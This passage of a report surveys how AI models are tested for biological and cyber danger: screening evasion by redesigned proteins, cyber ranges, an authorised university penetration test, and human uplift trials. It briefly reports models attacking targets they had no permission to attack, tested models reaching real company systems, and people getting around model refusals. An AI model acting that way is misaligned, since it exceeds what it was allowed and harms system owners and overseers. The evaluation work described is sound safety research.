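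The team worked entirely on computers. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) reports in *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that the team generated variants of 72 natural proteins, mostly toxins with a few from viruses. To judge which variants would probably work, the team used a program that predicts how a protein folds. They then sent the sequences to four developers of screening software. According to AIChE, the software failed to flag hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences, but missed a few percent after the developers updated it. Microsoft's summary of the published paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025), refers to thousands of missed variants. The larger number may include variants unlikely to work.

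The study was enough to reveal a gap in the software and close most of it, even though the team made no toxins. But it could not show whether the disguised proteins would have harmed anyone, because a protein's effect depends on fine details of its shape and chemistry. A variant can fold into nearly the right shape and still do nothing.

To find out, Ikonomova, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with harmless proteins and tested the results in a laboratory. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, they found that the tools could produce variants with a predicted structure similar to the original protein's, but the variants did not necessarily keep its activity. They concluded that the tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped the screening software. They added that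 testing such variants took considerable time, skill and money.

The gap in the screening software was therefore real, but the computer study alone made the danger look greater than it probably was. However, the preprint, *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies*, restricts its conclusion to common design models in use when the work began in early 2024. "Not reliably" also leaves open the possibility that the tools occasionally succeed. And the researchers had to assume that harmless proteins tolerate redesign about as well as toxins do, because testing this would have required making the toxins.

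The screening team treated its own data as hazardous too, warning that some of the data and code should not go into a public repository, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Efforts are being made to increase biosecurity*. Outsiders would need that material to check the study fully, but it could also help someone get past a supplier that had not updated its software.

### Real experiments on harmless material

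A laboratory study can also test whether a model gives good advice when real experiments produce unexpected results. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes such a study with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio. GPT-5 had to improve molecular cloning, a routine method of copying DNA in bacteria, to get more correct copies from a fixed amount of DNA. The study used a harmless gene for a fluorescent protein.

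For one stage of the method, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations in each of five rounds. Scientists tested them and gave the model the results. The model's instructions stayed the same throughout, and the scientists answered clarifying questions but offered no ideas. GPT-5 also suggested 13 changes to another stage in a single round. The best combination yielded 79 times as many verified copies as the standard method.

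OpenAI checked the result with repeated experiments because the first trials had measured each variation only once. When the scientists retested the eight best candidates from the five-round search, many had smaller effects than before. The 79-fold improvement in yield combines two changes. The more inventive one, which came out of the five rounds, improved the yield 2.6-fold, and a simple change in how the scientists handled the bacteria improved it 36-fold. The total depends heavily on how much room for improvement the standard method left. OpenAI compared GPT-5's version with that method, not with what a group of biologists could have achieved in as many rounds.

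The harmless gene and bacteria removed the danger of an accident, but the study left out much of what makes work on pathogens difficult. Trained scientists handled legally available materials in a proper laboratory. OpenAI had chosen cloning partly because it has well-controlled ingredients, a clear measure of success and results within a day or two. A weapon-maker could not count on any of these. The result could still carry some risk, because a better general method for working with DNA is useful to anyone who does such work. OpenAI itself noted that the results might have implications for biosecurity.

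Liu and colleagues ran a smaller laboratory check on the robot task from *ABC-Bench*. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote programs for a robot to join harmless pieces of DNA, while a human assistant told the model what was on the robot's deck and passed back any error messages. All three experiments worked, but three successes are too few to establish a high success rate. A model that succeeded only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three experiments about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

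### How well the stand-ins predict the real task

The model did better with the real robot than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect that it often failed to check its programs in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory the assistant kept returning errors until the program ran. The computer test therefore underestimated how well the model did in the laboratory, while the computer test of redesigned proteins overestimated the tools. So testers can't correct computer scores by assuming they are always too high or always too low.

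Different stand-ins also rank the same models differently. Beam came first of 13 models on questions about dangerous pathogens and eleventh on both of the *ABC-Bench* tasks that Reflection AI ran. Kimi K3 scored slightly below Beam on the virology questions but far higher on the disguising task, at 46.2% to Beam's 27.9%. Beam also rose from eleventh to fifth when Reflection AI counted only the best of three attempts at each sequence. If all these tests measured a single underlying ability to help with a biological weapon, their rankings should be more similar.

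Checking the stand-ins directly would require many attempts at the real task with models of different strengths, and a record of which attempts succeeded. Researchers use stand-ins to avoid running that experiment. They can compare one stand-in with a slightly more realistic one, as Li and colleagues did with their withheld questions and Ikonomova and colleagues did with harmless proteins, but they still have to assume that results from harmless material carry over to dangerous material.

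Even a stand-in that ranked models perfectly would not show the score at which the danger begins. Stronger models tend to be better at most things, so scores on a safe task and ability at a dangerous one could rise together for years before any model became useful to an attacker. Testers use expert scores in place of this threshold, and models have now passed the expert scores on all four written tests that Reflection AI ran.

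A model's failure on a stand-in can still be reassuring if, as Barnett and Thiergart required, the stand-in tests something the dangerous task needs. A model that can't help anyone join two harmless pieces of DNA is unlikely to guide them through something much harder. But this holds only for attackers who depend on the model for that step. Someone who already has the skill, or can hire someone who does, needs the model for other things, which the test may not cover.

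A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, so developers can draw different conclusions. Reflection AI judged that Beam added no material risk, citing its trial, the practical obstacles to misuse and the comparable open models already available to download. Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training, and now mainly asks whether a model could replace the rare specialists needed for a novel weapon.

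Written tests offer little help with that harder question. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, agreed that the model had probably not reached this level, but found that Anthropic's conclusion rested mostly on the judgment of a small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also questioned an automated test of the model's ability to design RNA sequences. Anthropic gave human participants two to three hours and the model about $50 of computing. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, and recommended giving the model a larger budget, or at least publishing how its score changed as the budget grew.

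## Simulated networks and permitted live targets in cyber tests

Unlike biology testers, cyber testers can often let a model carry out the real task, because a break-in hurts nobody if the tester owns the computer or the owner has agreed. They have to decide how closely the target should resemble a real victim. Some use a prepared puzzle on a single machine, and others have let models attack working networks with thousands of machines.

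### Puzzles and old flaws

Capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to retrieve hidden text from a prepared system, are the simplest targets. The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its tasks into four levels of difficulty, and in April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, on them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

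Each task tests one skill by itself. The model knows a weakness exists, it rarely has to combine several break-ins, and nobody is trying to stop it. The tests do little harm as long as the model stays inside the sandbox. The weakness usually exists only in the exercise, so the solution is of little use against real systems.

Other benchmarks use real software with flaws that its owners have since fixed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes several in its review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). CyberGym has 1,507 past flaws. The model reads a description of one and must make the old version of the program crash. The attempt counts only if the repaired version does not crash, which is meant to show that the model used the right flaw. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in a web browser's engine and gives partial credit on a scale of 16 abilities, the highest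 of which is running any code the attacker chooses.

Real software is messier than a puzzle, but the tester usually tells the model which flaw to use, and finding it may be the harder part of an attack. The model may also have read about an old flaw during training. Scores on these benchmarks can also make a model look less capable than it is. ExploitGym, a third benchmark, has 898 flaws, and its designers estimated that only 60–70% of them allow the kind of attack it asks for. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score. A raw score of 60% would look mediocre, but it would mean the model had solved over 90% of what was possible.

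A working attack on an old flaw is dangerous to anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Tests on known flaws can also uncover new ones. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws during an evaluation on recently disclosed ones.

### Attacks from start to finish

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's first widely reported range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses results from the range, groups the steps into nine milestones and describes the final goal as stealing data from a protected database. A model that doesn't finish the attack still gets credit for the steps it completed.

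Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an organisation with industrial control equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure provided little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

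A month later AISI tested a newer version. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* quotes AISI as reporting six completed attacks in ten on The Last Ones and three in ten on Cooling Tower. Anthropic's partners had also received the newer version, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, so AISI's April result probably understated what the partners' version could do. The evidence for this is modest, because if two equally able versions made ten attempts each on The Last Ones and succeeded nine times in total, the newer one would have at least six of those successes about 18% of the time. However, the newer version did better on both ranges.

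OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI needed a harder target and spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

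Unlike the older ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route deliberately left for the model to find, and its security controls were stronger. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models still solved it in every completed run. One run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault.

| Published | Range | Model | Complete attacks |
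|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

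Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate on this range, because such a streak would happen less than 5% of the time if the true rate were below about 78%. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of the models as "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in the company's safety policy.

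### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones has no defenders and little defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. On a real network, an intruder who set off as many alarms might be locked out within minutes. For this reason, the AI Security Institute limited its claim about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker can already reach.

Zero Energy is closer to a well-protected company, with automated security controls. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that it had no security team watching and responding, so tests on it could not show whether the models would escape notice or keep their access once somebody reacted. It is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through.

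Because of a setup mistake, the models began with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they started like an intruder who already has a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence that they can take over a network from inside than that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

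*AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, gives some idea of how defences might change test results. The AI systems sometimes got past the defensive software on its machines, but they left warning signals, their results varied greatly from run to run, and they struggled with long attacks after the first break-in. The models tested were from mid-2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra may be more reliable. The warning signals still matter, because if they aren't counted in the scoring, an attack that a security team might have stopped gets full marks.

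AISI called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right for cyber ranges, since the models might solve harder ones, but they might do worse against a network with people defending it.

### The effect of a larger budget

Testers measure a model's computing budget in tokens, the fragments of words that it reads and writes. On The Last Ones, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Models completed more steps as they used more tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with a larger budget. A model that stops at step 22 may therefore be capable of going further with more tokens.

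In a long attempt, the record of the model's work can grow too long for the model to read at once, so the surrounding software must condense it for the model to continue. A tester who lacks such software, or who stops early to save money, may get a lower score from the same model.

AISI's tests use different token limits. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability, measured in human working time, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later rose well above that trend. The February estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, one fortieth of the limit on The Last Ones. A fixed limit makes models easier to compare, but it may hide some progress if newer models can make better use of long attempts.

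Zero Energy suggests that money is becoming a minor obstacle. Constantin reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The European code's example of an outside attacker has a budget of up to a million euros, enough for thousands of such attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, but AISI noted that it might have with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

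### Does a realistic test need the internet?

Irregular, a company that tests models for leading AI developers, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers use the internet and a scenario without it is less realistic. One of its scenarios tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a production database. The model had to explore the employer's systems, find keys, extract data and try to avoid detection. If a model fails at this on a sealed network, the tester can't be sure it would have failed with the online manuals and tools that a real attacker could use.

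The argument is plausible, but Irregular gave no figure for how much scores fall when it removes the internet connection. It also made the argument while explaining how models in its own tests had attacked a real company's site. To measure the effect, a tester would have to run the same models on the same range with and without internet access.

The best evidence on the other side is Zero Energy, which Thesis9 reported that two models solved every time with internet access off throughout. A sealed test can therefore detect very advanced ability. When a model fails, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, the result is less informative because the missing connection might be the reason. The models most dangerous to connect will often be able to show their ability without a connection. This suggests testing on a sealed network first and considering a connection only if the model fails and the failure would affect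 a decision.

A tester can also simulate the outside world. In the AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), another AI model generated the responses to GPT-6 Astra's actions, so none of them reached a real system. AISI could switch off the filters that normally block such attacks and watch what GPT-6 Astra attempted. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets it had no permission to attack more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Simulation works well for finding out what a model is inclined to do, but it measures skill poorly because the simulating model can only estimate whether each attack would have worked.

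Irregular says that models went astray in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but it usually runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. At a rate of one in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 has about a 39% chance of including at least one such run (1 − 0.9999^5000 ≈ 0.39). At a fifth of that rate, the chance is still about 10%. The argument for internet access therefore depends on the whole batch being safe, and on someone noticing quickly if it isn't.

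### An authorised attack on a university

Companies often pay professionals to attack their networks and report the weaknesses, a service called penetration testing. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, gave the same job to AI agents and human professionals. The target was the computer science networks of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines in 12 sections. Outsiders could reach seven sections over the internet, and the other five required a private connection. Every participant had an account with a student's permissions.

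The university's policy on reporting flaws gave participants legal protection as long as they avoided destructive or excessively disruptive actions. Ten professionals received $2,000 each and agreed to work for at least ten hours. A researcher watched each AI agent continuously and could stop its program, shut down its machine or cut its connection, while a member of the university's IT staff watched the network. These precautions were necessary because even ordinary exploration can slow a service that people depend on, and a successful attack can change or expose their data. None of the agents left the permitted area.

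Lin and colleagues built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which one AI model supervises others and a separate component checks their findings before submission. They scored each valid finding on its technical difficulty and severity, and gave more credit for showing that an attack worked than for identifying the flaw. They ran ARTEMIS for 16 hours but counted only the first ten, to match the professionals' time.

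The better version of ARTEMIS came second with 95.2 points. One professional, who had explored the network from outside before the official start, scored 111.4, and the other nine scored between 25.4 and 90. Nine of the 11 findings ARTEMIS submitted were valid. A cheaper version that used only GPT-5 scored 53.2, ahead of five professionals, and cost about $18 an hour. Lin and colleagues put a professional's cost at $60 an hour.

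GPT-5's score depended heavily on the agent software: it scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent. On Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, the model had done almost equally well with ARTEMIS (48.6%) and CyAgent (45.9%), and Lin and colleagues attributed the difference to chance. A tester who had compared the two only on Cybench would have seen no reason to prefer ARTEMIS. Two other agents refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same underlying models and had no refusals.

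ARTEMIS still missed some flaws that people found. When the researchers had it try again with hints of varying detail about four of these flaws, it found each one at least once. It could exploit them but had not noticed them without help, so its original score understated what it could do with a knowledgeable person directing it.

The study differed from a real attack because the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. This left the live network without a real defence, much like a simulated range. The study included ten professionals and ran each agent once, so another trial could have ranked them differently. The models it tested are now more than a year behind the best.

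The supervision would be hard to scale up. A researcher can watch a handful of agents for a few days, but Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, too many for a person to watch each one.

When AISI tested its own cloud platform, it used a target between a simulated network and a live system. For two weeks, its staff used several advanced models to look for security flaws in a staging version, a copy that engineers use to try out changes. The copy had much of the complexity of a working system, but an error during testing was less likely to interrupt anyone's work. AISI reports that its staff found and fixed several real problems.

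Lin and colleagues released ARTEMIS for anyone to use. They argued that defenders need affordable tools, that other researchers must be able to check the results, and that the added danger was minimal because comparable agents already existed. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the NCSC had seen a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. The agency linked the rise partly to freely available frameworks of the same general kind as ARTEMIS, built for authorised testing. It named Artex, not ARTEMIS, as the most prominent. The NCSC added that these tools gave attackers no new ability, only more speed and scale at a lower cost. This partly supports Lin and colleagues' argument, but speed and low cost still help attackers.

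### Flaws that nobody knew about

The most direct way to test whether a model can find new flaws is to have it look for them in real, current software. Irregular's FrontierCyber gives the model real software and hardware and a concrete security goal. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any at the highest level, "Elite". Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide.

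Such a test is realistic because the answer does not exist in advance, but this also makes it harder to score. An expert may have to confirm that each reported flaw is real, and nobody knows how many the model missed.

Finding a real flaw also creates a danger that a capture-the-flag task does not. The flaw exists in every copy of the software, possibly on millions of machines. Once the model finds it, the record of the test contains information that could help an attacker. The danger lasts until the software's owner writes a patch and users install it.

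In coordinated disclosure, security researchers tell a system's owner about a flaw privately, allow time for a repair, and publish the details afterward. This was simple in the university study, where one institution owned the network and had fixed every flaw before publication. The process is slower for widely used software, because the owner can write the repair but cannot make everyone install it. The repair can also show attackers where the flaw was. A model that is good at turning known flaws into working attacks gives users less time to update.

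Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not release the model to the public. According to foxphilip, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, Anthropic gave about 50 trusted organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could repair their software first. Anthropic provided up to $100 million in free usage.

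Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations and found that the total was 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. In November the head of the NCSC said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had repaired more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

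It is harder to tell how many attacks the restricted release prevented. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had been releasing patches at record rates and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. When AI-assisted attacks did rise that autumn, the NCSC said that none of the flaws they used were new. Defenders may have patched the new flaws before attackers could use them or, more simply, attackers may not have needed new flaws while so many old ones remained open.

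Restricting access also had drawbacks. foxphilip argued that middle powers were losing access to strategically important capabilities. Organisations outside the programme could not use the model to check their own software. Anthropic also could not control its competitors. By June, OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5, which some people thought was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview.

### How large the jump was

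Epoch AI tried to settle that dispute in June 2026 by gathering the public evidence. It separated finding a flaw from turning a known flaw into a working attack, two abilities that people often confuse.

Epoch AI found a clear jump when it combined about 15 benchmarks into one index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The disagreement arose partly because some testers compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as strong as GPT-5.5. Several benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the two models.

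Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. The surge in recorded flaws coincided with both the new model and a great deal of new spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used several AI tools. Only one was real, and it was minor. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite researcher, but that earlier models were already very good too. Mythos Preview's practical advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

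Sceptics had relied heavily on work by the security company AISLE, which showed that small, cheap models could recognise some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a forum post, points out that AISLE asked the models to reason about attacks, not to build them. AISLE acknowledged that building them might require a Mythos-level model. The post also notes that AISLE's researchers later rediscovered one of the flaws using cheaper models but did not claim to have rediscovered a second.

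Distinguishing between finding flaws and exploiting them seems to be the right way to read this evidence, which also shows how quickly a benchmark can stop being useful. Epoch AI had welcomed ExploitBench as one of the newer tests on which models still had room to improve. By autumn, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score, so the test could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model.

### Live networks compared with ranges

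The university study exposed weaknesses that a simulation could easily have missed. Four-fifths of the professionals found a serious flaw in a machine that they controlled through a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS, which worked through text commands, overlooked it. ARTEMIS looked up the product online, reported some minor faults and moved on, so in this case internet access did not make up for its difficulty with the interface. It also mistook failed logins for successful ones. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not open the page. The designer of a simulated network would be unlikely to include all the conditions that led to these results, which affected how the people and machines ranked.

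Live tests also led the university and AISI to repair real weaknesses, whereas solving a simulated range makes no real network safer. Even the unintended attacks of summer 2026, when models under test reached real systems, gave some evidence about ordinary security, since most succeeded by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

Ranges have given better evidence about complete attacks. Lin and colleagues counted separate flaws and prohibited destructive actions, so their study could not show whether an agent would take over the whole network. The models on Zero Energy took over a network with their safeguards off, and AISI could let them try without endangering anybody's files. Repeating the attack a dozen times under the same conditions also gave AISI a success rate, which a single live trial cannot provide. AISI could also compare three models and measure the cost of success.

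A live network is also difficult to reuse. Once the owner repairs the flaws, the next model faces a harder target, but leaving them open to keep the comparison fair would put real users at risk. Lin and colleagues propose building copies of live environments that researchers can run repeatedly. A copy could keep the old servers and awkward screens that made the university network realistic, and the university could repair the original.

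## Trials that measure how much a model helps people with biology

A model's own score doesn't show what a person can do with its answers, as Reflection AI's small planning trial with beginners suggested. Uplift studies measure this directly. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, these studies can be harder than question sets and closer to the real risk.

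### How an uplift study works

Researchers recruit people with a chosen level of skill, randomly assign each person to one of two groups, and give both groups the same task. One group can use the internet, and the other can use the internet and the model. If people could choose their group, more motivated or skilled people might choose the model, and their better results would look like an effect of the model. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, which tend to shrink as the groups grow.

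These trials need a comparison group with internet access but not the model, because much dangerous information is already public and a model that only repeats what a search engine finds adds little. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports that such information was easier to find online than the company had expected. At the end of a trial, graders score the outcome, ideally without knowing which participants had the model. The outcome may be the quality of a plan, the number of correct answers or the success of a laboratory procedure.

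A person using a model can rephrase a question, correct the model's mistakes and ask for more, and so may get more out of it than a fixed test would. But people also ask the wrong questions, miss errors and ignore good advice, so access to a model can make their results worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main name for these studies, partly because the word doesn't specify the direction of the effect.

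Comparing people who use a model with people who have only the internet shows whether the model helps at all, but not whether one more model adds to the danger when people can already download others. The comparison is also becoming artificial, because search engines now display AI summaries, which researchers have to block for the internet group.

The university hacking study compared AI agents with professionals, so it measured what the agents could do by themselves and not how much they helped anyone.

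### What a trial can leave behind

A trial can teach participants lasting skills, give some of them access to a model with reduced safeguards, and leave behind written attack plans. OpenAI noted that each repetition of a trial would expose a new group of people to sensitive information, and that other developers' trials would expose more people. This was one reason it limited its study to 100 participants.

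OpenAI gave each of its five tasks a different biological agent and process so nobody could combine the answers into a plan for one weapon. Participants had to be US citizens or permanent residents, pass a criminal background check and sign a confidentiality agreement. Those with access to a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions worked under supervision at a secure site, without their phones. OpenAI withheld the task list and marking scheme.

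Laboratory trials need further precautions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a trial that used a harmless virus and deliberately unconnected materials, so the tasks together did not form a procedure for making anything dangerous. Participants had safety training first. An advisory board that included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing the results before approving publication.

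The precautions also weaken the measurement. Under OpenAI's security rules, participants had at most five hours, and GPT-4 could not browse the web or use data-analysis tools. The time limit probably mattered little, because only two of the 100 participants failed to finish. The missing tools could have mattered more. With so few participants, the study could detect only very large effects. Because each task used a different biological agent, nobody had to take one project from beginning to end, which may be the hardest part.

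### Two studies of early models

In January 2024, the research organisation RAND published the first of two studies, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model from summer 2023. All teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person.

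Four biology experts and four security experts scored each plan from 1 to 9. RAND multiplied the average biological and operational scores and took the square root, so that a high score in one area could not fully make up for a low score in the other. One plan averaged 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, so its overall score was 2.37, compared with 2.88 under an ordinary average.

Teams with a model scored 3.30 on average, and teams without one scored 3.52. The 95% confidence interval calculated from the published scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. This is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, so a large improvement is unlikely but a modest one is possible. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

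RAND concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the abilities of those models. That was reasonable for the models as the teams used them, but one of the two refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. Team members also mattered more than the model. An extra team skilled at getting around refusals had the highest score, 5.24, but RAND found that its biological knowledge came mainly from careful reading of published papers. That team's score was also not subject to a final round of discussion, which had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

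OpenAI published its GPT-4 study the same month. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university biology course, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, access raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Average completeness scores rose by 0.82 and 0.41 respectively.

None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. If it had tested only total accuracy, without the correction, the gain would have been significant. The correction reduces the risk of false alarms, but OpenAI argued that missing a real danger could be much worse than a false alarm. It described the result as at most a mild uplift.

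The experts seem to have gained more than the students, but only the experts had the version of the model without refusals. The students spent a lot of time trying to get around the standard version's safeguards. The study therefore can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the safeguards.

### Anthropic's planning trial

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan. One group had basic internet resources and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, whose GPT-4 study was by then more than a year old.

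Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which participants with Claude Opus 4 scored higher and made fewer critical errors than those without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which reviews earlier trials, gives the increase in scores as 2.53-fold. The trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model with stricter safeguards.

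The increase is in marks for a written plan. An attacker with Claude would not necessarily be 2.53 times as likely to succeed, because a plan can earn most of the marks and still contain an error that would make it fail. The groups were also very small, with nine people in each. A trial that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.4 times the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual scores vary. It will usually miss a moderate effect, and the effects it does detect will tend to look larger than they are.

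### Beginners in a real laboratory

In June 2025 Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argued that existing tests could not answer the most sceptical critics, who doubt that information is the main obstacle to making a weapon. Answering them would probably require trials in which people do physical work.

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had similarly noted when it began working with OpenAI that earlier experiments covered only written tasks. It later ran its own pilot. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that the pilot was too small to give statistically significant results, and Hong and colleagues count it among studies with ten participants or fewer. The main findings came from watching people work with the AI, which helped the researchers identify several points where controls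 might hinder misuse without blocking legitimate work.

The trial by Hong and colleagues at the research group Active Site was much larger. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

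Participants attempted five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The main outcome was success at three of the tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four people with a model completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without one (6.6%). People with a model were 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Having a model could therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter of what it was without one, or raised it to more than two and a half times that rate.

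The researchers had expected many more successes, with 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group finishing, a ratio of about 2.15. The interval includes that ratio, so the trial can't rule out the relative improvement it was designed to detect. A gain of more than 20 percentage points looks very unlikely, because even at the interval's upper limit, 2.62 times the internet group's rate, only about 17% of the model group would finish. Hong and colleagues estimated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

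The individual tasks gave some evidence that the models helped. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance among all participants, but it was significant among those who attended nearly every session. After seeing the results, the researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to the AI would raise success on a typical task of this kind 1.42-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

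Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group than of the other group completed each of 21 steps. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so a few able people can raise the completion rates across a whole task. A separate analysis that took this into account put the probability that the models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

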